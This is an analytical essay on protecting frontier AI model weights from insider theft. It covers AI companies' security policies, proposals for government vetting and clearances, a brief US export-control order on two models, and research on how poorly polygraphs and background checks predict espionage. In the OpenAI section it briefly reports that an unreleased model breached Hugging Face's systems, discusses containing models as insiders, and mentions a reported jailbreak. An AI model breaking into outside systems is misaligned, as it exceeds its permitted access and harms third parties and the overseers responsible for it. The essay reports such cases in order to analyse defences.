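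Anthropic says openly that the goals in its roadmap are not hard commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review, thezvi complains that even the policy's supposed commitments bind the company very little. The record of one project partly supports the complaint. Anthropic wanted to find out how its work would run under extreme security, including on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 it postponed the first deadline from May to September and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had broadly succeeded, but that it had mostly built prototypes to measure how much productivity would fall and had not concentrated on the matching physical security. Anthropic publishes these changes, which is useful, but outsiders cannot make the company keep to the original plan.

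Anthropic took a more substantial step in November, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the safeguards around its weights, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more research into similar environments. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said no security incident had prompted the delay.

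Anthropic does not mention background checks in its current policy, so the policy gives outsiders no claim about vetting to rely on. Anthropic may still run checks, because a company can vet its staff without saying so publicly, and it redacts the public roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections.

### Google's credit for background checks

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind, gives some weight to vetting. Version 3.1, from April 2026, introduced "Security Level 2+". It starts from RAND's SL2, which does not plan for insiders, and adds measures against insider threats and well-resourced outsiders without state backing. Google recommends this level for models that could substantially increase the harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation.

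Google says the added measures "may include, for example" dedicated insider risk teams, as well as background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access. With this wording, Google could leave out any one of them and still claim to meet the level. Google also does not explain what a background check covers or whether it repeats the check after hiring.

Google doesn't exclude any group of insiders by name, but it doesn't say whether an employee recruited by a foreign state counts as an insider threat or as part of a state attack. Its reasons for not recommending more security suggest that it did not set the level with such an employee in mind. For weapons, it argues that the people a model would help most have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. This overlooks an employee who steals the model and gives it to them. For cyberattacks, Google concedes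 that well-resourced states might want the model. But it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the harm, so it thinks stronger security would hinder innovation too much to be worthwhile.

Google judges that the risks of insider misuse at these levels are "effectively addressed by our baseline controls", such as background checks and access restrictions. It concludes that it needs no further measures for now, but it continues to watch for future risks.

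Google is claiming that vetting has an effect, but the claim is hard to use. Google doesn't separate the effect of vetting from that of access restrictions, so its statement could be true even if access restrictions accounted for nearly all of the effect. It also publishes no evidence that the checks identify harmful employees. It tests its security infrastructure with simulated attacks, but these do not test the background checks. The statement also appears in Google's discussion of how people might misuse a model, so it doesn't support a claim that background checks stop spies from stealing weights.

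Google recommends stronger controls for models that accelerate AI research. Once a model has substantially sped up AI progress, Google recommends security aligned with RAND's SL3. This may include measures to prevent anyone from gaining access alone. For a model that can fully automate a research team's work, Google recommends SL4, which further isolates the weights, but says the whole industry must adopt this level.

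Google explains in a footnote that it follows the goals and principles of RAND's security levels, not the specific measures. It can therefore protect a model at SL3 without adopting RAND's six-monthly screening or its limit of 20 people who may copy the weights. Google may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. A review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new level but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. That criticism applies especially to insider misuse, where outsiders have only Google's word that its controls work.

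The table compares the two companies' published positions.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders in scope | Employees in general under ASL-3; as an industry recommendation, everyone up to the chief executive | "Insider threats" at Security Level 2+, with no definition |
| Insiders excluded | Sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, since May 2025 | None by name; unclear for employees recruited by a state |
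| Staff checks | No mention of background checks in the current policy | Background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access, as examples |
| Access limits and multi-party control | Two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing data | Access restrictions; at SL3, possible measures against access by one person alone |
| Monitoring | AI review of development records, planned for January 2027 | Insider risk teams and round-the-clock incident response, as examples |

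### OpenAI's emphasis on outcomes

OpenAI's commitments are harder to compare. In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. For a model with "Critical" capabilities, the framework also requires safeguards during development. This second rule matters more for insider theft, because employees can access the weights long before any customer uses the model.

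Both rules set an outcome without specifying which insiders the safeguards have to stop, or whether the company should do this by screening people or by restricting them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, describes the framework's appendix on security controls for High capabilities as mostly principles and themes. One of these is "Zero Trust", the idea that a system should verify every request, whoever makes it. A company that fully applied this principle would not exempt anyone from the other controls because of a clean background check. But an outsider cannot tell from a principle how many people may copy the weights or who has to approve a copy.

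In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a separate section on managing security risks. OpenAI (2026) said the new framework explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

OpenAI's security statements that August responded to a different kind of insider, its own AI models. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was preliminary evidence that another, Astra, might have Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said these developments had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Some of this work could also protect against theft by employees.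 For example, a limit on the data leaving a training cluster would stop an engineer as well as a model, as long as the engineer could not switch it off. But containing a model would not show that the limit works against employees, so OpenAI would also have to test it against people who know the system and may be able to change it.

OpenAI may soon replace its 2025 rules. It was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A new version could state which insiders are in scope, as Anthropic did in 2025. Outsiders would learn more from that than from another general promise of strong security.

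### Staff screening and former intelligence officers

Google has changed its published policy on staff screening since 2024 by adding Security Level 2+, but this doesn't show that it now screens more people or screens them more thoroughly. The same document lists background checks both as an addition to Security Level 2 and as an existing baseline control, so Google may have written down what it already did.

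There is better evidence that AI companies are hiring counter-intelligence staff. *Help wanted*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in November 2026, cites the hiring tracker Revelio Labs, which calls such recruitment a new phenomenon at leading AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia have advertised more of these jobs in the past couple of years. Most pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

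OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), to its board and its safety and security committee in June 2024. Anthropic added David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director, to the national security advisory council it launched in August 2025. These people can influence priorities and budgets, but their appointments reveal little about how either company vets ordinary job applicants.

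The advertised jobs are closer to daily security work. OpenAI was looking for a senior investigator with counter-intelligence skills, and Anthropic for an engineer to track sophisticated attackers. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer at the consultancy Control Risks, told Reuters that companies value such experts for spotting employees who steal trade secrets and outsiders who try to blackmail or coerce executives. She teaches executives that a seemingly chance meeting at a gym or coffee shop could be an attempt to recruit them. Unlike a hiring check, this work can detect employees who become a threat after they are hired. The Reuters report gives no figures for how many insiders such teams have caught or how many applicants the companies have rejected.

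Executives pose a particular difficulty. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at ASML, which makes machines for producing chips, estimates that 90 percent of companies completely ignore the risk of a spy compromising an executive. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security staff, says even a well-staffed team cannot dictate an executive's private life: "Security teams don't have a veto." However, a company can give its security staff a veto over access to the weights, and Anthropic's recommendation to the industry would require controls that bind even the chief executive. Such a veto would offer little protection if the chief executive could suspend it or dismiss the person who used it.

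## Proposals for clearances and government checks at AI companies

A private employer can ask applicants about their foreign contacts, but it cannot check the answers against an intelligence agency's files. Several advisers to AI companies therefore want the US government to help with vetting, either by granting clearances to AI staff or by running narrower checks. They expect different things from this help, and all of them also want strict limits on access.

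### What the proposals ask for

In the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on model weights, proposed a national programme that would let the United States raise AI systems to SL5 if necessary. CISA would work with DCSA to develop a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, while trying not to slow hiring too much. Nevo thinks the screening may require exceptions to employment law and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

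Screening is only one of Nevo's personnel measures. He also wants companies to harden every interface to the weights, including those insiders use, so that nobody acting alone can take or alter them. Government teams would attack these defences every quarter, sometimes with an insider's credentials. In the counterintelligence part of the plan, he asks the government to clear key industry staff faster so that it can share classified information with them. He does not present a clearance as proof that a researcher can be trusted with the weights.

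The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, has gone into much more detail. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its work, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, assign every position in a company one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary staff to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. The requirements accumulate:

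- Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire, and the company checks it against sources that a private employer may lawfully use.
- From SenL-3, employees report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs.
- From SenL-4, the company interviews the employee and their references, and the employee gives notice of travel.
- At SenL-5, employees also accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

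The task force would have the company repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and monitor staff in between. RAND asked for screening every six months at SL3, so the task force would rescreen the most trusted people less than half as often, even though its highest level is meant to stop far stronger attackers. Such a large difference suggests that the intervals are based on judgement rather than on measurements of how quickly trustworthy people become untrustworthy.

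Thiergart and colleagues describe private-sector vetting as "inherently limited" and give that as a reason for requiring two people to authorise critical operations. If the operation involves weights, at least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian. Even custodians are not allowed to be alone in the rooms that house the protected network, and a physical limit on outgoing data has to protect the weights if every other measure fails. The task force uses vetting to choose who fills the most sensitive roles, but passing does not exempt anyone from supervision.

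The SL5 Task Force has not settled whether companies can manage the vetting alone. Its *Personnel Screening*, a revised version of the rule, lets a company either enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates and judges its staff, or use its own five-level system. The task force expects the partnership to provide the strongest assurance but does not estimate how much stronger. The government might need new legal powers to take part.

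The third proposal relies most on government methods. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting personnel and facility clearances for private AI companies. A company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work. For personnel, the government could either extend clearances to researchers in sensitive roles or run only selected parts of the clearance investigation, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. A full investigation can cover mental health treatment and social media, and may include a polygraph.

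The agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts, who scored possible priorities for importance and cost-effectiveness. Enhanced background checks were among the ten most cost-effective priorities, in tenth place, but not among the ten most important. The ten most important included two technical ways to protect model weights: hardware that shields them while a model runs, in fourth place, and a tamper-resistant module to hold them, in eighth.

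These proposals are not fully independent of one another. Nevo is a senior author of both the agenda and his own plan, and Gekker contributed to the task force's standard. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI developers. They disclose that several recommendations could bring Irregular business, but the ones they name concern testing, auditing, investment and standards, not background checks. The shared authorship is a larger problem here than Irregular's commercial interest, because it makes agreement among the proposals weak evidence that deeper vetting works.

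### What the government offered in June 2026

The government took up part of this programme on 5 June. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA until 3 October to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and better protection for data centres.

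Companies may therefore decline, and the agencies can form a partnership that involves no vetting. The president did not specify which employees the agencies would check, what records they would search or whether they would grant clearances. He also left CISA off the list of agencies responsible for the partnerships, although Nevo wanted it to lead the work on screening. A company that joins a partnership would have to describe the checks it receives before it could claim any reduction in insider risk.

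ClearanceJobs, a news site for people who work with clearances, describes a provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act for an "AI Security Playbook" that would cover insider threats, clearance decisions, counterintelligence and the protection of model weights. The site calls vetting a central line of defence and expects demand for cleared AI specialists to surge. It stands to benefit from that demand, and it offers no evidence of how many thefts vetting would prevent.

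### Three different uses for a clearance

Advocates of government vetting often combine three aims that need different evidence. The most ambitious is to predict betrayal. Gekker and colleagues have this aim in mind when they praise the government's assessment of the "whole person". The value of that assessment depends on how well it predicts betrayal, and none of the three proposals gives a figure for this.

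A more modest aim is to find foreign ties that appear only in government records. An intelligence agency might know that an applicant's former business partner works for a foreign spy service. The applicant would be unlikely to disclose this on a company's questionnaire, and no commercial database would contain it. The agency only has to hold the record and match it to the right person, so this kind of check could be useful even if nobody can predict who will become disloyal.

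The company would learn far more from a match than from a clean result. A match could be enough to keep an applicant away from the weights. But if the agencies hold a revealing record on one in five foreign agents who apply, a clean result would reduce the chance that an applicant is an agent by only about a fifth. The agents who pass would include those whose service worked hardest to keep them out of the files.

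The third aim is to let company staff receive classified warnings. If an agency learns that a foreign service is targeting a particular research team, it may be unable to tell the company unless someone there holds a clearance. Clearances can serve this aim even if the clearance process doesn't predict betrayal well, as long as the government is willing to share its secrets with the people it has cleared.

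This third aim also fits existing law best. The law requires that a person with a clearance need classified information for their job. A security chief who receives warnings may meet that requirement, but most researchers do not. This aim would therefore justify clearing a handful of people at each company, perhaps in security and senior management, but not hundreds of engineers. Clearing the security chief would provide no evidence of the engineers' loyalty. Some warnings may not require clearances, since Gekker and colleagues also suggest that the NSA's AI Security Center give companies unclassified information about how foreign states target AI staff.

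A company could therefore have good reasons to clear some staff and ask for checks of foreign ties even if screening turned out to be very poor at predicting betrayal. It should credit each use separately. If a warning leads the security chief to suspend a transfer of weights, the company should credit the warning and the suspension rather than the screening, because the clearance didn't identify a thief.

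### Whether missed agents justify deeper checks

Gekker and colleagues argue that ordinary background checks may not keep out capable agents of foreign states, and that AI companies therefore need deeper ones. They cite North Korean workers who got technology jobs under stolen identities and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion holds only if deeper checks would have caught enough of these people.

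The examples do not establish this. A stolen identity is a reason to verify identity better, for example by meeting applicants and taking their fingerprints, which does not require investigating their debts or mental health. The Google conviction shows that an employee stole secrets, but not that a clearance would have prevented the theft. That depends on what an investigator could have found beforehand and whether an adjudicator would have refused access because of it.

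A foreign intelligence service can also try again after a rejection. The table uses invented detection rates and assumes that each agent has the same chance of passing the check, regardless of whether the others pass.

| Share of agents the check catches | One applies: the agent gets in | Three apply: at least one gets in | Three apply: at least two get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% | 97% |
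| 40% | 60% | 94% | 65% |
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 10% |

If a single insider can steal the weights, a company facing three agents gains little by replacing a check that catches 10 percent of agents with one that catches 40 percent. The chance that at least one gets in falls only from 99.9 to 94 percent. Even a check that catches 80 percent lets at least one through about half the time. The company has to assume that an agent may already work there, whichever check it uses.

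The deeper check is worth more if the company already requires two people to approve a copy, because the foreign service then needs two agents inside. If the service sends three, the chance that at least two pass falls from 97 to 65 percent with the deeper check, or to 10 percent with the best one. This supports combining the measures. The argument is weaker if the service trains all three agents to pass in the same way, since they would then tend to succeed or fail together.

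Gekker and colleagues also warn that one compromised insider could remove years of research "in minutes". This is a better argument for output limits than for deeper vetting, because a company where one insider can do this remains exposed to anyone the investigators miss. The agenda partly reflects this, since its proposals include enforcing need-to-know rules and repeating the vetting as circumstances change. Research on screening is needed to establish how often deeper checks identify people who pose a risk, because the failures of ordinary checks don't show this.

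### The order that cut off Anthropic's foreign employees

A week after the memorandum, another part of the government restricted foreign access to two AI models without vetting anyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it shut down both models for all customers.

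The order was an export control. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence for any such release of the two models.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) attributes the decision to a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, and it thought the evidence was too weak to justify the order. In both accounts, the concern was who might use the models, not whether an employee might steal the weights.

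The government removed the controls in two stages. On 26 June, it lifted the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of other organisations, in a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this exemption applied to Mythos 5. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The episode lasted 18 days. A senior Commerce official later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

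The order applied regardless of employees' conduct. It covered a foreign researcher with years of good service on the same terms as one hired the week before, but did not cover an American whom a foreign intelligence service had just recruited. The government could have reasons to control exports this way, but a company could not count the order as evidence that it had screened its staff for insider risk.

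### Individual assessment or limits by nationality

The dispute over foreign employees continued after the withdrawal. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models. In late 2026 Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that AI companies hold sensitive information and have too few federal safeguards. Mint reports that her group is particularly worried about foreign nationals. Kremer pointed out that a spy could learn a company's plans and partners without stealing a model.

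Limits by nationality have some practical advantages. A company can apply them within days, and they do not depend on an investigator's ability to judge character. A foreign government may also find it easier to pressure its own citizens, especially those with family at home. Export law already takes nationality into account, so the government would not have to invent a new category.

Just Security proposes that companies assess people individually. The proposal is modeled on a US arms-export rule under which nationality alone does not bar a person from access. For certain transfers, employers instead look for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their officials. A company could ask about such contacts when someone has relatives and investments in a country of concern, without questioning every citizen of that country.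 Asking a US citizen the same questions might reveal foreign pressure that a restriction based on nationality would miss.

Excluding foreign staff could deprive American AI companies of many of their best researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. This overstates how many people a nationality limit would exclude, since some have become citizens and others are Americans with foreign degrees. But it also reports that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China. If American companies turned many of these people away, some might take what they know to Chinese competitors, and the United States would lose secrets without any theft. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*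 (2026) also raised the June order's implications for American competitiveness.

Supporters of nationality limits can reply that individual assessment only works if the assessor can tell who is dangerous. If deeper screening predicts betrayal poorly, it is no more accurate for foreign employees and may be less so, since an American investigator could struggle to verify a life spent abroad. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists equivalent screening for people who are not US citizens as an unsolved problem. These difficulties are a serious objection to relying on individual checks, but they don't show that nationality predicts betrayal any better. A broad limit would certainly exclude many harmless people to exclude a few harmful ones.

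In California, an employer that buys an investigative report on an applicant must disclose the nature of the inquiry and let the applicant request a copy, in addition to meeting the federal notice and permission requirements. Just Security cites Senate testimony that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they would not want a suspected agent to read the assessment. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access.

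Withholding the government's reasons for a recommendation would protect intelligence sources but make mistakes harder to find. An employee could lose a job over a false match and never learn what to correct. The company could not tell whether a recommendation rested on a confirmed relationship with a spy or on a relative's address. It also could not measure how often the recommendations were right, which it would need to know before relying on them heavily. An independent appeal body with access to the files could help employees contest false matches, and the government could publish overall error rates to help companies judge how reliable the recommendations are.

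Just Security proposes that companies match the depth of vetting to the harm each person could do. Most employees would need little more than a check of their immigration status and a check against government lists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests for dangerous abilities would face questions about foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights would get the closest scrutiny. Companies would also record what employees ask internal models and what the models produce, because a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file.

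Some Chinese nationals would need more than a favourable assessment to do controlled work. Export rules have no general exception for them like those for citizens of partner countries, so a company may have to apply for a licence for each person and keep them away from the controlled work while it waits. The arms-export rules are stricter, and the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that companies may have to exclude them from work designed to draw weapons-related information out of a model, but not from using models in general. Companies can apply this narrower limit only if they can separate the two kinds of access, which they would also need to do to contain an American insider.

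## What research on screening for spies has measured

The case for deeper government vetting depends on how well it can predict betrayal. Researchers have tested one part of it, the polygraph, in dozens of experiments. A polygraph records physical responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. When the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), eleven US agencies were using polygraphs to screen staff. The review focuses on the Energy Department's laboratories, but its main example applies to any imperfect test used to find a few spies in a large workforce.

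### How accurate the polygraph is

The council based its estimates of accuracy on 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most about mock crimes. In such a study, the examiner can ask whether someone took a particular file home yesterday, and there is little doubt what a truthful answer would be. A screening examiner has no incident to ask about, so must use general questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone without authorisation. An honest employee who once said too much over dinner may not know how to answer, and may react nervously as a result. Only four of the 57 studies added general questions to imitate screening. The council found only one field study that bore directly on screening before employment, and it was flawed.

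The National Research Council measured polygraph accuracy with an index on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median score in 52 sets of laboratory data was 0.86. A test with that score would rate a randomly chosen liar as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person 86 percent of the time, which does not mean that 86 percent of its results are correct. The council thought real examinations were less accurate than this, because their conditions vary more and people have much more at stake than in a mock crime. It concluded that polygraphs can detect lies about a specific incident at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", and that they are almost certainly less accurate in screening.

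Screening applicants is even harder, because the employer wants to know what they will do later. A polygraph may catch an applicant lying about past drug use, but the employer still needs a reason to think that drug use or lying about it leads to espionage. The National Research Council found no explicit statement of a plausible theory for such a link, let alone evidence for one.

Spies can also prepare for a polygraph, because people can consciously alter every response it measures. The council warned that well-resourced adversaries have the strongest incentive to learn how. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) describes two American agents whom Cuba trained in 1985, partly with practice polygraphs. One of them, Ana Montes, became the top intelligence official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for 17 years.

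### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show what these limits mean for screening, the council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it expected from any real polygraph. The agency has to choose a threshold, which sets how suspicious a chart must look for the person to fail. With a "suspicious" threshold, the test catches most spies but fails many loyal employees, while with a "friendly" one it passes nearly all loyal employees but misses most spies. The first four rows of the table are the council's figures, and the last two are derived from them.

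| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

At the suspicious threshold the test flags 80 percent of spies and about 16 percent of loyal employees, so it is five times as likely to flag a spy. That sounds useful. But there are 999 loyal employees for every spy:

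- Spies flagged: 80% of 10 = 8.
- Loyal employees flagged: 16% of 9,990 = 1,598.
- Share of flagged people who are spies: 8 ÷ (8 + 1,598) = 0.5%.

The friendly threshold is much more selective. It flags 20 percent of spies and only 0.39 percent of loyal employees, so a spy is about 51 times as likely to fail as a loyal employee. But 39 of the 41 people who fail are loyal, and 8 of the 10 spies keep their access. This threshold classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, while passing everyone would classify 99.9 percent correctly without catching any spies.

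The National Research Council found that the ratio of false alarms to spies caught depends far more on the base rate, the share of the group who are spies, than on the test's threshold or accuracy. The next table keeps the same two thresholds and changes only the base rate.

| Share of the group who are spies or guilty | Flagged people who are guilty, suspicious threshold | Flagged people who are guilty, friendly threshold |
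|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% |

The top row resembles a criminal investigation in which the police have good reason to suspect everyone they test. The polygraph may help there and still be nearly useless for picking a spy out of a laboratory's payroll. The bottom row may be closer to the truth for people with clearances. In *Cold War Spies*, Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than 1 in 100,000 people with classified access commit treason. Undetected spies would raise that figure, but the council judged that the base rate for the most serious threats would be very low even if there were ten times as many of them as the press had reported.

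If agencies used polygraphs for screening at all, the council recommended that they treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors similarly follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, but the council knew of no such follow-up test for spies. At the suspicious threshold, investigators would have to examine 1,606 people and identify the 8 spies among them by some other means. If they could do that reliably, the agency would have less need of the polygraph. Meanwhile, loyal employees under suspicion might lose months or years of work. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were in effect suspended for years.

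Agencies seem to have avoided this by using friendly thresholds. The Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, about 3 percent, produced significant responses or substantive information. A suspicious threshold like the one in the example would have flagged about 1,400 people. After the FBI discovered that its agent Robert Hanssen was a spy, it tested about 700 staff, and fewer than 1 percent of the cases remained unresolved. The council calculated that Hanssen would probably have passed three such tests during 15 years of spying, even without trying to beat them.

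Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a person is not a spy. In the council's example, a pass at the friendly threshold lowers the chance that a person is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,245. Yet after meeting with counterintelligence officials, the council believed that many of them regarded anyone who passed as cleared of suspicion. It warned against relaxing other precautions because someone had passed, and concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees.

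The Energy Department later cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. With the suspicious threshold, testing 2,500 loyal people instead of 20,000 would produce 400 false alarms instead of 3,200. But a person who failed the test would be no more likely to be a spy, unless spies were more common in the smaller group.

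### What a background investigation adds

Background investigations rely on records and interviews, not on physical responses, so the polygraph's error rates can't be used to estimate how often an investigation is wrong.

The base-rate problem still applies, and the rejection rate limits how accurate an investigation's rejections can be. The Moynihan Commission's *Personnel Security*, part of an official inquiry into US government secrecy, cites a 1993 finding that more than 96 percent of the Defense Department's clearance decisions were favourable. Suppose an agency investigates 10,000 people, 10 of whom would become spies, and rejects 400. Even if the 400 included all 10 future spies, only 2.5 percent of the rejected people would have spied. If they included just 2, the share would be 0.5 percent.

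The other rejections may still have been justified, since an agency may have good reasons to refuse a clearance to someone who drinks heavily or lies on forms, whether or not that person would ever spy. In a 1988 report that the commission quotes, RAND asked whether the clearance system was meant to stop espionage or to deal with behavioural problems more broadly. The answer determines what counts as success, because a system could be good at identifying unreliable employees but poor at identifying spies. A company worried about the theft of model weights would need to know which of these it was paying for.

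Some research has measured how much adverse information investigators find. The *Personnel Security Survey*, a document in the CIA's released records, compared how often sources such as police records, credit records and personal interviews produced adverse information. It also looked at cases in which the agency decided against the person. An agency can use such a comparison to judge which sources are worth the money. But the comparison measures success by the agency's own decisions, so it cannot show whether the people rejected were more dangerous than those accepted.

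### What researchers counted among caught spies

The most extensive published counts of American spies come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Defense Department founded in 1986 after a run of espionage arrests. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) covers 117 people and draws on press reports, biographies and other open sources. Herbig's report extends the series to 209 people and includes related offences such as leaks, export violations and economic espionage.

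Most of these people held clearances. Of the 110 people for whom Wood and Wiskoff had this information, 80 held a clearance when they began spying. Herbig's figures include 138 people with a clearance, 62 without one and 9 whose status is unknown, so 69 percent of those whose status is known had passed a government investigation. Some of the 62 had probably passed one earlier, since ten relied on their memory of classified information and two had kept material to sell after losing their access. Another 22 relied on an accomplice's access or memory.

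The share of spies without a clearance rose from 18 percent of those who began before 1980 to 43 percent of those who began in 1990 or later. A broader definition of espionage is a likelier explanation for at least part of this rise than better vetting that forced spies to operate from outside. Herbig notes that the authorities increasingly treated other offences as espionage, including some that involved information that was never classified. Classic espionage for a foreign government fell from 95 percent of cases in the 1980s to 78 percent in the latest period.

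It is harder to establish how many people decided to spy after they had joined. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, judges this to be more common than joining with a hidden intention to spy, and Martin and Mercer likewise think most harmful insiders turn after hiring. The case studies support this indirectly. Heuer reports in *The Insider Espionage Threat* that about 75 percent of the Americans with security clearances arrested over two decades had either approached a foreign service or joined a friend who had. Wood and Wiskoff classed 73 of 116 people as volunteers and 26 as recruits of a foreign intelligence service.

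However, these counts show who made the first move but not when. A volunteer might have planned to sell secrets before applying for the job, and a foreign service might recruit someone after twenty years of loyal work. Age is another rough clue to the timing. Of the 67 people in Herbig's latest group, 34 were at least 40 when they began spying, which for many would be well into a career. One was Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer with a Top Secret clearance, who met a Chinese graduate student at a conference when he was 59 and began giving her classified information. No investigator could have found that relationship when Bishop first applied for access. A later check might have found it, but he altered her name on his disclosure forms to look like a man's.

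Kendall Myers and his wife are clear exceptions. They had already agreed to work for Cuba when he sought a government job that would give him access to secrets. They had also made illegal trips to Cuba, which an investigator might have discovered. The State Department still gave him Secret and later Top Secret clearance, and the couple spied for 30 years. Montes, too, had agreed to spy before she began her career in defence intelligence. These two cases show that an investigation can miss an infiltrator, but not how often it does.

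### Why these counts do not measure accuracy

The high share of cleared people among spies mainly reflects who has the opportunity to spy. People without access to secrets have little to betray, and in the United States a clearance is the normal route to access. The count of 138 cleared offenders therefore does not show that clearances don't work.

To know the predictive validity of clearances, a researcher would need to know how many would-be spies the process turned away. Nobody observes this, because a rejected applicant never gets the access that would put the prediction to the test. The same 138 offenders are compatible with very different success rates:

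| Would-be spies rejected (invented) | Cleared people who spied | Share that vetting stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 | 0% |
| 138 | 138 | 50% |
| 1,242 | 138 | 90% |

A government could learn what people it had judged unsafe would do with secrets only by giving them secrets and waiting to see.

The second column omits undetected spies. If as many cleared spies had escaped notice as had been found, the bottom row would fall from 90 to 82 percent. Undetected spies may also differ from those who were caught. In Wood and Wiskoff's data, 44 percent of volunteers failed at their first attempt, compared with 4 percent of people recruited by a foreign service. If recruits are also more likely to escape detection entirely, the published counts overstate the share of spies who volunteer. Policy affects the counts too. The Carter administration began to prosecute espionage more aggressively in 1977,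 and cases that earlier administrations might have kept quiet became public.

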